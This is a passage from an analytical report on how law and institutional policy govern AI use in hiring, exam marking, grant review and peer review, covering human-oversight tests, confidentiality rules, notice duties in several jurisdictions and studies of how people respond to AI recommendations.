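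The guidance is not yet binding. In November 2026, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described its work on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO plans a statutory code of practice on the subject, which courts will have to take into account, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

### Wider triggers in American hiring law

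Some American hiring rules apply even when software only assists a human decision. California's civil rights regulations on employment, in force since October 2025, cover systems that make a decision or facilitate a human one. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to give notice when they use AI in recruitment or hiring, and its statute sets no minimum level of influence. New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower, covering only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a score meets that test if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights a score at 40% and two other criteria at 30% each is covered, but one that weights all three equally probably is not.

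The recruiter who reads every application but is swayed by the score would usually be covered by the California and Illinois rules but not by Article 22. The American rules mostly provide notice, bias audits or protection from discrimination, and do not include a general right to have a person decide. They also apply only to employment, so they don't protect students or grant applicants. The European rules cover all of these people and give them more protection, but only when there is almost no human involvement. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local government innovation body with the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that even when Article 22 does not apply, public bodies in the UK will often still have duties of human review and transparency under wider data protection or public law.

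### Whether people correct the AI

Legal tests like the ICO's assume that a trained person with authority to disagree will sometimes do so. *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 University of Washington study by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, examined this assumption in hiring. The researchers recruited 575 people online, 528 of whom gave usable data, and showed them job descriptions with five résumés each. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Each did the task once without AI and three times with made-up AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race.

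Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. For high-status jobs, the predicted probability that a participant would choose mostly white candidates was 49% without AI. It rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white ones. When the AI was moderately biased, it favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by them.

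This is strong evidence that a person in the process may not remove a bias, but weaker evidence that people will accept bad advice. The qualified candidates were equally good by design, and the AI never recommended the unsuitable one, so following the AI did not lower the quality of the choice. Each participant saw only one list from each kind of AI, so they had little chance to notice a pattern that a recruiter might spot after a few hundred applications. They were also not professional recruiters. However, a recruiter choosing between similar candidates at about a minute per résumé is in much the same situation. Earlier studies have produced conflicting results on whether people amplify or reduce AI biases, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge.

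People can ignore AI in other circumstances. At the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference, organisers used LLMs to comment on reviews that reviewers had already submitted, mainly on vague criticism, apparent misunderstandings and rude wording. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of the reviewers and interviewed nine for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* Of those surveyed, 78% said they had intended to revise their reviews and 57% did so. More experienced reviewers were less likely to make changes. Most of the revisions reviewers described added detail or made the wording clearer, and one reviewer said the changes had not affected their decisions. The participants were volunteers and probably keener than most. In the organisers' randomised trial of more than 20,000 reviews, reviewers revised only about a quarter.

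Timing may explain part of the difference. The Washington participants saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, whereas the ICLR reviewers had already written theirs down. But the ICLR tool commented on how reviewers expressed their judgements and gave no verdict to follow, so comparing the two studies can't show whether timing mattered.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argued that people generally cannot do the job these policies give them, and that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look safe and letting agencies and vendors avoid blame. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and get public approval before adopting it. The ICLR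 results suggest that some forms of oversight may work, but he seems right that the evaluator should have to supply the evidence. Most of these rules currently let an evaluator simply assert that a person was involved.

### Three hard cases

A recruiter receives 2,000 applications, software ranks them, and she opens only the top 20. Those 20 applicants may well get a human decision, but the other 1,980 are rejected because of a ranking that nobody checked. The ICO gives a similar example, in which a tool rates candidates red, amber or green and a manager only glances at the reds before rejecting them. It counts those rejections as solely automated even though a person clicked the button, and this recruiter never looked at the 1,980 applications. Under British law the employer owes those applicants the new safeguards. In the EU it needs an exception to reject them this way, and after SCHUFA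 it would struggle to argue that the ranking was only preparation for a decision.

The employer might reply that a person chose to stop at 20. The ICO accepts that software makes no decision of its own when it applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop takes. But here the software's evaluation determines who is in the top 20. A better reply is that recruiters have always stopped reading at some point, and an applicant near the bottom of a paper pile had no legal complaint. That is true, so the law now protects her better against a ranking that may be quite good than it once did against the order in which applications arrived. Still, the employer has an easier way to comply in the UK than reading the remaining applications, which would take 33 hours at a minute each. It could admit that the rejections are automated and offer a human review to those who ask.

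It is harder to say whether a panel member makes a human decision when she reads an AI summary instead of the grant proposal. The summary contains no score or recommendation, so it is hard to call it a decision even in the broad sense of the SCHUFA judgment, and she has full authority to vote as she likes. A court would probably treat her vote as a human decision. But under the ICO's draft criteria she should take into account the relevant data, and she has seen only what the model selected. If the summary leaves out the pilot results that made the project credible, she will mark it down as speculative, believing that she has judged the proposal itself.

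Officials have always relied on summaries by their staff, but they could ask the person who wrote the summary what was left out. If one panel member relies on an AI summary, the damage is limited when three outside experts have read the whole proposal, but if all ten members read only the same AI summary, they vote on a proposal that no human on the panel has read. None of the rules above clearly covers this case, and the funder may not know that it happened.

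A marker who sees the AI's mark before giving her own can still meet all of the ICO's criteria if she reads the script, understands the system and is free to award any mark. Her mark then counts as a human decision under European and British law, and it also satisfies Ofqual's rule that AI must not be the sole means of determining a mark. But the Washington experiment suggests her marks are likely to drift towards the AI's. If the AI gave a script 11 out of 20, for example, she might give it 12 when she would otherwise have given it 14.

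An exam board could measure this drift by having some markers mark a sample of scripts blind and showing other markers the same scripts with an AI mark that the board has deliberately raised or lowered. If moving the AI's mark by four points moves the markers' average by three, the markers are adding very little. Counting how often markers agree with the AI would not reveal this, since a good marker and a good system should agree most of the time. The board could also hide the AI's mark until the marker has entered her own, and send large disagreements to a second examiner. That would protect her independence far better, but every script would still need a human marker, so the board would gain accuracy and save little money.

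## Confidentiality: putting a submission into an AI tool

A reviewer who pastes a grant proposal into an outside chatbot may breach confidentiality even if the chatbot has no influence on the result, because the proposal contains unpublished ideas that she promised to keep secret. If she then copies the chatbot's opinion into her review, the applicant can also complain that a machine did the judging that a specialist had agreed to do.

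Policies often merge two separate complaints, that a submission was shared with an outsider and that a machine judged it. The British government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, which covers schemes in which applicants review one another's proposals, bans reviewers from preparing reviews with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) "to protect confidentiality". But if a reviewer runs a model on her own laptop with the internet switched off, no outsider sees the proposal. The ban's stated purpose then doesn't apply, though the applicant can object just as strongly that a machine wrote the review. Conversely, someone who asks a public chatbot to convert a proposal's budget into euros has shared confidential material with a company, although the chatbot plays no part in judging the proposal.

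Keeping the model private can make the judging worse. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) tested three LLMs as reviewers of 50 papers from the 2026 ICLR conference. OpenAI's GPT-5 was used over the internet, while two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, ran on the researchers' own machines. Human reviewers had scored the accepted papers 1.53 points higher on average than the rejected ones. The gap was 0.87 points for GPT-5 and 0.09 for Qwen, and Llama scored the rejected papers very slightly higher. The human scores had helped decide which papers got in, which likely favored the humans on this measure but doesn't explain the difference between the models. Newer open models may do better, but in this study a reviewer who chose a model only for confidentiality would have used one that barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected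 ones.

### The bans of 2023

In April 2023 the neuroscientist Greg Siegle heard another scientist at a conference praise ChatGPT as a quick way to draft critiques for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Other listeners nodded, and Siegle and several colleagues then warned NIH that allowing ChatGPT to write grant reviews was "a dangerous precedent", according to *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review* (Kaiser, 2023, copy on STM Publishing News).

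The complaint was about AI judging applications, but NIH responded mostly to the risk of sharing them. *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023), notice NOT-OD-23-149, barred reviewers from using LLMs and similar tools to analyse applications or write critiques, because there is no guarantee of where such tools send data or who sees them. Reviewers had to sign a new agreement not to upload application material to online AI tools, and only those who needed a technology for accessibility could seek an exception. The ban is wider than the reason for it, since it also covers a reviewer who analyses an application with an offline LLM and shares no data.

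The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across most other sciences, chose narrower wording that December. In *Notice to Research Community* (2023), it told reviewers not to upload proposals to "non-approved" generative AI tools, because it regarded anything put into a tool outside its firewall as entering the public domain. It thought no tool available at the time met its confidentiality standards. An approved tool behind the firewall would remove that concern, and NSF did not prohibit reviewers from asking such a tool to evaluate a proposal.

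Funders in Australia and Britain acted at about the same time. On 29 June, Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, NHMRC (2023), told reviewers not to enter any part of an application into an AI system, citing privacy law and the confidentiality section of its own statute. The Australian Research Council (ARC), which funds other disciplines, followed on 7 July after learning of reviews that ChatGPT had apparently written. In September, a group of British funders agreed that nobody should use generative AI to review grant applications, according to Smith (2023) in *Research funders agree joint approach to generative AI in funding applications*.

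In 2023 such rules gave applicants some protection against having their submissions shared and against having them judged by AI. The most capable tools were online, so a reviewer who obeyed an upload ban had little opportunity to delegate her judgement to AI. But the protection against AI judging was a side effect, and it gets weaker as secure and offline tools become easier to use.

Both American rules outlasted that period. NIH had not withdrawn its notice by August 2026, and NSF still had its own notice on its website in May. *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* (Jacobson, 2026) lists the improvements that NIH's review centre had made or planned, and AI reviewing is not among them. NIH has handled the volume of applications by having its committees discuss fewer of them. In *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*, it expected the next round to exceed its record of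 33,640 applications and kept the share that most committees discuss at 30–35%, down from the usual half. NIH's staff do use AI for other work. Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026) reports 124 uses across the agency in fiscal 2025, including analysis of its grant portfolio.

### A separate rule against delegation

In March 2026, the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the EU, addressed the two complaints separately in *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, its guidelines for panel members and outside reviewers. Under the confidentiality principle, reviewers may not send a proposal to an external AI system. Under the non-delegation principle, they may not give any AI system, wherever it runs, the task of understanding or evaluating the proposal.

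The ERC then gives examples. A reviewer may not save time by having a model on her own computer summarise the proposal instead of reading it, because she would no longer be evaluating the work as the applicant described it. She may not ask a private tool whether the project is novel or its methods are sound. She also may not have it draft a review for her to rewrite, or ask it whether her finished review misses anything important, since deciding what is important is part of her job. If her university runs an AI system under a contract that rules out storage, training on the data and unauthorised access, she may upload the proposal to it, but she still may not use it for any of the tasks above. She may use AI to polish her language and look up the topic, as long as she reveals nothing from the proposal.

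The ban on checking for omissions is the hardest of these to defend if the aim is good decisions. Fichtl and colleagues recommend that reviewers form their own view and only then look through AI comments for points they missed, which is very close to what the ERC forbids. In their tests, GPT-5 raised 46% of the human reviewers' concerns that another model had classified as most serious. Its reviews were much longer than human ones, but when the researchers allowed for length, it was still about as good as a human reviewer at finding the problems that other reviewers had found. An applicant might well prefer a reviewer with that help to one without it. But the ERC treats forming a judgement as a human responsibility, so even a tool that found every flaw would be off limits.

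The European Commission has a looser rule for the experts who evaluate its research proposals. They may use AI if they can keep the proposal confidential, guard against errors and bias, and keep a record of their use that they can show the contracting body on request, according to K-ERC's *유럽 내 연구 평가에서의 AI 활용 지침* (2026), a Korean guide to European rules. An applicant could therefore send similar proposals to two EU funders, only one of which lets AI help assess them.

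### From bans to managed use

A rise in applications has given funders a practical reason to reconsider their bans. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) describes research showing that applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. Some funders have slightly relaxed the rules for reviewers. Others have kept those rules but themselves use AI on applications, which matters more to the applicant.

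Australia did the former on 28 April 2026. Under NHMRC's *Revised policy on use of generative artificial intelligence in grant applications* (2026), reviewers may use AI to refine the wording of their comments, but must rely on their own expertise to evaluate and score applications. In a joint announcement with the ARC, NHMRC (2026) advises reviewers to treat anything they enter into such a tool as potentially public. NHMRC's staff also use Microsoft's Copilot for tasks such as classifying research topics, but NHMRC says in its transparency statement that it does not rely on generative AI for decisions.

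The ARC (2026) is more explicit about judging. Its assessors may use AI to improve grammar and readability, but should not use it to judge an application's quality. The ARC treats entering application material into a public tool as a serious breach. It will ask assessors about their AI use and remove any assessment where it suspects inappropriate use. Removing the assessment helps the applicant directly, because punishing only the reviewer would leave the suspect assessment in place.

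The British funders revised the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement* in June 2026. Reviewers still may not enter applications into generative AI tools to develop their reviews. But the revision added that the funders themselves may "process" applications with business versions of AI tools that they have assessed for security, though they do not use generative AI to make funding decisions. The signatories include UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, and the medical charities Wellcome and Cancer Research UK.

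"Process" is vague. Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* gives two examples, which are checking whether an application is eligible and whether it falls within a scheme's remit. It rules out using the tools to assess quality or aid funding decisions. But an application that fails an eligibility check does not normally reach the people who assess quality, so an error at that stage could lead to rejection, just as a bad review could. The risk is small if a member of staff confirms every failure, but Wellcome does not promise this.

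A secure tool that keeps an application safe when Wellcome's staff use it would also keep it safe when a reviewer does, so confidentiality alone doesn't explain why the two groups are treated differently. Part of the explanation may be that a funder can't easily check which tool a reviewer is using at home. The rest must be that funders want reviewers to do their own judging, which UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* makes explicit. Its assessors may use generative AI to refine language, but not to understand, summarise or evaluate an application. Cancer Research UK's *Use of generative AI in funding applications* forbids reviewers even to edit their critiques with AI, but justifies this by confidentiality and intellectual property.

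UKRI may eventually use AI to assess applications. It wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031, and one of eight measures it is introducing from October 2026 is to explore AI-assisted assessment. It will begin with a trial that compares AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. The trial cannot give anyone an unfair result because those decisions have already been made. Applicants could still object to their applications being shared, depending on where the model runs and what UKRI told them when they applied.

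ARPA-H, a US government funder of ambitious health research in the same federal department as NIH, already uses LLMs on live submissions. Because it expected heavy interest in IGoR, a programme on AI-enabled biomedical research, it announced a pilot of secure LLM tools for the initial review. According to *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews*, the tools organise and summarise "solution summaries", the short outlines that proposers submit first, and pick out key information. Human experts remain responsible for evaluation and decisions. *Use of AI tools in ADVOCATE proposal reviews* describes the same arrangement for a programme on AI agents in heart care.

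The outline stage matters because ARPA-H then either encourages or discourages a full proposal from each team, and strongly recommends that only encouraged teams submit one. Typically no more than two federal staff evaluate a proposal, according to the agency's general guide for applicants. With so few readers, nobody may notice what an AI summary left out. ARPA-H does not promise that its experts read every outline in full.

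### What applicants can do

ARPA-H is more open than the British funders about when it uses AI. It put a notice about the pilot on the IGoR programme page and undertakes to disclose any such use in the solicitation, the document that sets the terms for proposals. For ADVOCATE it updated the solicitation, so some teams may have started work before they learned of the pilot. The British funders have published a general statement that they may process applications with AI, but have not undertaken to tell individual applicants whether they did. Wellcome requires applicants to declare substantive use of generative AI on the application form, but does not promise to tell them if its staff put the form into an AI tool. SBRI Healthcare, a British funder of health innovation, is more specific. Its *Acceptable use of AI in an SBRI Application Process* (2026) tells applicants that AI helps to summarise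 reviewers' feedback and that staff check the summaries before sending them.

None of these funders lets applicants decline, so in practice the only way to refuse is not to apply. An ARPA-H applicant who objects can post a question on the programme's FAQ page, but cannot ask for a purely human reading there.

The complaint routes are mostly designed for misconduct by individuals. NIH has a public mailbox for concerns about review, Cancer Research UK asks people to report potential breaches of its policy, and UKRI can ban someone from reviewing after it upholds an allegation. But an applicant who receives a fluent, vague, anonymous review usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it, let alone whether her proposal went to an outside company. And if the funder ran the AI in line with its policy, nobody has broken a rule. She can then write to UKRI's policy feedback address, but that won't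 change what happened to her application.

### Journals and conferences

In May 2026 Fichtl and colleagues collected the rules on reviewers' use of AI at 63 leading AI conferences and 48 prominent medical journals. Thirty-two conferences allowed some use, 13 prohibited it, 17 had no policy and one, AAAI, ran its own AI review system. Twenty-eight journals prohibited it, 18 allowed some, one had no policy and one ran its own system. These are the top venues in two fields, so little can be inferred from them about publishing in general. The rules are also an unreliable guide to what reviewers do. The paper cites a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI.

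Of the 18 journals that allowed some use, 15 forbade uploading manuscripts. That rule leaves unclear what reviewers may do with a model running on their own computers. The other three, including the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *BMJ*, required reviewers to disclose their AI use. Among the 26 highest-ranked conferences, the researchers recorded a disclosure requirement only at ICLR. They did not record whether any venue had to tell authors what reviewers disclosed.

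Some conferences now supply the tool themselves. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for conferences on language technology, began trialling a reviewer assistant in May 2026. It hosts the system itself, which greatly reduces the sharing problem, and deliberately limits what the system does, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026). The paper also finds better evidence that AI policies have spread than that they work.

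Most medical journals subscribe to the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). The January 2026 version, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, describes manuscripts as the authors' privileged communication. It says editors, reviewers and publishers should not upload them to an AI system that cannot assure confidentiality unless the authors explicitly permit it. Under this recommendation, a journal does not need the authors' permission to use a tool that assures confidentiality.

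The committee is less clear about who should be told that AI was used. It recommends that people who use AI at any stage disclose the tool and its purpose, but doesn't specify to whom. Reviewers should tell the journal (*Use of AI by Reviewers*). Journals should tell authors their policy on AI in review, and should disclose any use of AI for copy-editing in their information for authors (*Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*). An author may thus learn that the journal uses AI for copy-editing, and that reviewers may use it under certain conditions, without finding out that one of her own reviewers used it.

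A few venues tell authors directly when AI is used in review. The journals of the University of Santiago, Chile, have the clearest rule. USACH's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* requires editors and reviewers to disclose any use of chatbots in evaluating a manuscript, both to the authors and to one another. AAAI's organisers clearly labelled the AI review that each main-track paper received in 2026, so authors did not have to rely on reviewers to disclose it.

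| Evaluator | Who may use AI, and for what | What the submitter is told |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | Reviewers may not use it to analyse applications or write critiques, apart from agreed accessibility tools | The public ban |
| NSF | Reviewers may upload proposals only to approved tools | The public rule |
| UKRI | Reviewers may refine their language; staff may process applications in secure tools | A general statement that processing may happen |
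| Wellcome | Reviewers may use it for side tasks without entering the application; staff may check eligibility and remit | The public policy, with examples |
| ERC | Reviewers may refine their language and search for background, but not obtain summaries or assessments | The public guidelines |
| NHMRC | Reviewers may refine their wording; staff may classify research topics | The public policy and a transparency statement |
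| ARPA-H | The agency may summarise outlines with secure LLMs before experts evaluate them | A notice for each programme that does so |
| ICMJE journals | Reviewers may do what the journal permits, and should tell the journal | The journal's general policy, and a request for permission if the tool is not secure |
| AAAI-26 | The organisers supplied one AI review for each main-track paper | A label on that review |

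### Whose secret it is

Confidentiality rules arguably protect the evaluator's process more than the submitter, and much of the funders' own reasoning supports this. NIH describes confidentiality as essential to "the exchange of scientific opinions and evaluations", which is mainly a concern about candour among reviewers. NSF wants to keep reviewers' identities and panel records secret as well as proposals, and worries about legal liability and trust in the agency. The reviewer also promises confidentiality to the funder. The funder decides what to do if she breaks that promise, and can lift the restriction by approving a tool without consulting the applicant. Secrecy also makes it harder for the applicant to find out that AI judged her work.

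A leak can hurt the applicant more than anyone. A rival might learn of her method before she publishes it, or she might lose the chance of a patent because the idea is public. NSF lists researchers' loss of control over their ideas among the reasons for its rule, and the ICMJE lets authors decide whether an insecure tool may be used. Confidentiality rules therefore do help submitters, but they do not protect their interest in a fair judge. ICLR publishes its submissions and reviews online, so its authors have little secrecy to lose, but they care as much as anyone about who assesses their papers.

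An evaluator that wants people to do the judging therefore needs a rule about judging, as the ERC, UKRI and the ARC now have. If it relies on an upload ban instead, approving a secure tool can remove the applicant's only protection against AI judging, even if no one has decided that AI should judge.

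## Notice that AI is used

If a funder approves a secure AI tool for its reviewers, applicants can count on learning about it only if the funder tells them. A notice can contain much more than the fact that AI is used. Suppose a hotel chain's software scores Dana's recorded interview for a hotel manager job before any recruiter watches it. If the chain tells her only that it uses AI in recruitment, she stops assuming that a person will judge the interview, and she can apply elsewhere if she objects strongly. She learns little else, because the statement would also be true if the software only scheduled interviews.

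The chain could also say at which stage it uses AI. Dana would then know that the software assesses her first and that a low score may mean no recruiter ever watches her. The chain could also tell her what data the software uses, which matters most when something about her might distort the score. If she stammers and knows that the software analyses speech, she can ask for a different format.

The weight of the AI's output is harder to state truthfully. The chain might tell Dana that the score counts for 30% of the decision, but if recruiters open only the fifty highest-scoring recordings, the score alone decides the rest. A more informative figure would be the share of last year's rejected applicants whose applications nobody opened. None of the hiring laws described below requires employers to publish that. The notice could also tell her whom to ask, how to request an accommodation for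 a disability, and whether the chain offers any other way to be assessed.

### When the notice comes

Only notice given before submission lets people change what they submit or decide not to submit. But it can't cover whether the AI affected their result, and they may overlook it in a long job advertisement. People have the most reason to read a notice that comes with their result, and it can include what the AI did in their case. By then, though, a job applicant can't do the interview in another format unless the employer agrees to assess her again.

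An evaluator could instead inform only those who ask. This takes the least effort, and it suits details that few applicants want, such as how long an employer keeps recordings. But people ask only if they already suspect something, so they won't ask to see a file they don't know exists. Applicants suing the hiring-software firm Eightfold allege that it compiled automated "dossiers" on them without transparency, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*.

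An evaluator can also give notice after a person has submitted her work but before judging it. The person must then either accept the use of AI or abandon work she has already done. This is better than telling her after the judgment, but much less useful than a line in the original advertisement.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses a tool covered by the law must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days beforehand. The notice must state that the employer will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Employers must also publish the type and source of the data and their retention policy, or supply this information within 30 days of a written request. The law also requires a recent independent bias audit and a public summary of its results.

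The notice must also explain how to ask for an alternative selection process or an accommodation, but the city's rules do not require employers to provide an alternative process. The rules also let employers give notice in a job advertisement or on the careers section of their website, so candidates may have to look for it.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports at 18 and notices at 13 (about 3%). The 378 employers without notices weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some presumably used no such software, and others could have decided that their tools did not "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion, the threshold described earlier. Employers make that judgement themselves and don't have to publish it, so an outsider who finds no notice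 can't tell whether an employer is exempt or breaking the law. The paper's title refers to this problem.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mainly on complaints and had received two in the first two years. It had also checked 32 employers itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same employers. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline did not reach the department.

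Complaints are a particularly poor way to enforce a duty of notice. Candidates can complain about a defective notice, but those who receive none usually don't know that software screened them. Employers who give no notice are therefore the least likely to attract complaints.

### Illinois

Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* has made it a civil rights violation for an employer not to tell "an employee" that it uses AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline and similar decisions. The act sets no deadline, form or content for the notice. It also doesn't clearly cover job applicants, since the definition of "employee" in the same part of the law includes applicants for apprenticeships but doesn't mention others. Lawyers read the act as covering job applicants, which makes sense because employers recruit and hire people who don't yet work for them.

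The legislature left the details to the state's civil rights agency. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026) would have required employers to put the notice in every job posting, and to notify existing staff and their unions each year and within 30 days of adopting a new system. Each notice would have had to include:

- the system's developer, product name and vendor
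- the employment decision that it influences
- its purpose and the categories of personal data it processes
- the types of job for which the employer uses it
- a contact for questions
- the right to request a reasonable accommodation.

This covers nearly everything Dana would want to know except the weight. The trigger was also very broad, because any AI output that "influences or facilitates" a decision would have counted. The department's examples of purposes that an employer might have to disclose included summarising résumés.

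On 2 June 2026, 18 days after proposing the rules, the department postponed the rulemaking and cancelled the public hearing so that it could work with other state agencies, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). It gave no new timetable. The duty to give notice stayed in force, so Illinois employers must comply without official rules on what counts as notice. A cautious employer might follow the withdrawn rules, while another might add a sentence to a staff handbook that applicants never see. Since 2020, employers who use AI to analyse video interviews have also had to notify applicants and explain the technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment Update*.

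### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which its supporters called the first comprehensive one in the United States, never took effect. After two years of delays, failed amendments and a federal lawsuit, the state replaced it with a narrower law, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the new law covers software that materially influences decisions about individuals in employment, education and several other fields. Its duties start on 1 January 2027.

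In Colorado, an employer must give an applicant clear and conspicuous notice before using such software on her. If the employer turns her down, it has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language. She can then request the personal data the software used, correct factual mistakes and ask for a human review. The 6 May version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also let her ask for the software's name, version and developer. Of the laws described here, Colorado's best matches notice to what an applicant can use at each point, because the first notice lets her decide whether to apply and the second arrives when she has a reason to act.

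According to the law firm ZwillGen, a link on a job posting is enough notice before use in Colorado, whereas the repealed act also required contact details and an explanation of the system's purpose and the nature of the decision. The current law does not cover tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. An applicant whose recruiter read only an AI summary of her résumé would have been owed notice under the withdrawn Illinois rules but is owed none in Colorado, so she would have no reason to suspect the summary if it left out her best experience.

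The rules that Colorado's attorney general proposed in August 2026 treat ranking more strictly. The state would presume that the software materially influenced the decision whenever a recruiter consults its ranking and picks one of the highest-placed candidates, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* (2026) reports that the rejection notice would also have to give the main reasons for the result and any scores or inferences that led to it.

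Businesses have objected to the presumption and the timetable. The rules were still an interim draft at the hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the final version. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Only that office can enforce the law, and until 2030 it must usually give an employer 60 days to fix a violation before suing. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticises the law because people cannot sue when their own rights are violated and because many of the bodies likely to use such software are exempt.

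### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or marks exams as high-risk. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. It also requires any organisation that uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people to inform those people that they are subject to it. The article doesn't specify when this second notice must be given or require it to include anything else, although the act's preamble adds that people should be told the system's purpose and the type of decision it makes.

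These duties apply more widely than those in Article 22 of the GDPR because they also cover AI that only assists a person. Systems that perform a narrow procedural task or merely prepare for a human assessment are exempt, unless they profile people. Software that scores candidates on their personal traits would normally count as profiling.

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May, the EU's institutions reached a political agreement to delay parts of the act. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the agreement among the signs of growing concern about overregulation. The agreement moved the start date for hiring and education systems to 2 December 2027. Until then, if a recruiter in Munich reads an AI score but makes her own decision, the act doesn't oblige the employer to tell the candidate about the score.

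| Law | When people must learn | What they must learn | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | At least ten business days before use | That the employer will use the tool, what it assesses, and how to request an alternative or accommodation | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | No set time | That the employer uses AI | In force since January 2026; detailed rules withdrawn |
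| Colorado's 2026 law | Before use, and within 30 days of an adverse decision | That the employer uses the software; afterwards, the part it played | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Workers before use; candidates at no set time | That they are subject to a high-risk system | Due to start on 2 December 2027 |

These laws protect few submitters outside hiring. Illinois and New York City regulate employers. Colorado and the EU also cover education, which protects some students, but none of these laws protects firms bidding for contracts or scientists whose papers go to an AI reviewer.

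### How notice changes what people submit

Telling people that AI will assess them affects what they submit. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, PNAS, 2025) reports 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. Those who believed that AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical, and played down their intuition and emotions, compared with those who expected a human assessor. The researchers attributed this to a common belief that AI values analytical qualities most. Prompting participants to consider that AI might also value intuition and feeling reduced the shift.

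If Dana hides her warmth because she thinks a machine won't appreciate it, both she and the hotel chain could lose out. She conceals a quality that a hotel manager needs, and the chain may prefer a worse candidate. Whether this changes who gets hired depends on which qualities the software scores highly.

Keeping quiet about AI gets employers more natural answers only while candidates assume that a human is judging them, and it exploits the same false belief that made secrecy objectionable in the first place. As people come to expect AI everywhere, they will adapt to it whether or not anyone tells them. A fuller notice is the better remedy. Candidates in these experiments had to guess how an AI would judge them, and New York's duty to list the qualifications and characteristics that a tool assesses is the part of its law most likely to stop them guessing wrongly. Such a list would also make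 the software easier to game, but exam boards have long accepted that problem by publishing their mark schemes.

### Trust in those who disclose

Evaluators have their own reason to avoid giving notice. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found across 13 experiments that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. In one experiment, students' trust in a professor was about 16% lower when the professor admitted using AI for grading. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use, so evaluators have some incentive to disclose it if they expect people to find out. Where detection is unlikely, as it seems to be in New York, they have an incentive not to give notice.

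How people react seems to depend on what they think the AI did. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls et al., 2026) cites research in which an "AI-generated" label on news headlines did harm mainly because readers took it to mean full automation. It also cites a study of machine learning experts that found no penalty. Experts who knew whether a person or an LLM had written an abstract rated every version higher than those who had to guess. These studies concern AI-written text, not AI judging, so they are only suggestive here. Still, an employer whose recruiters watch every interview would probably lose less trust by saying so than by stating vaguely that it uses AI.

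### What authors must declare and reviewers need not

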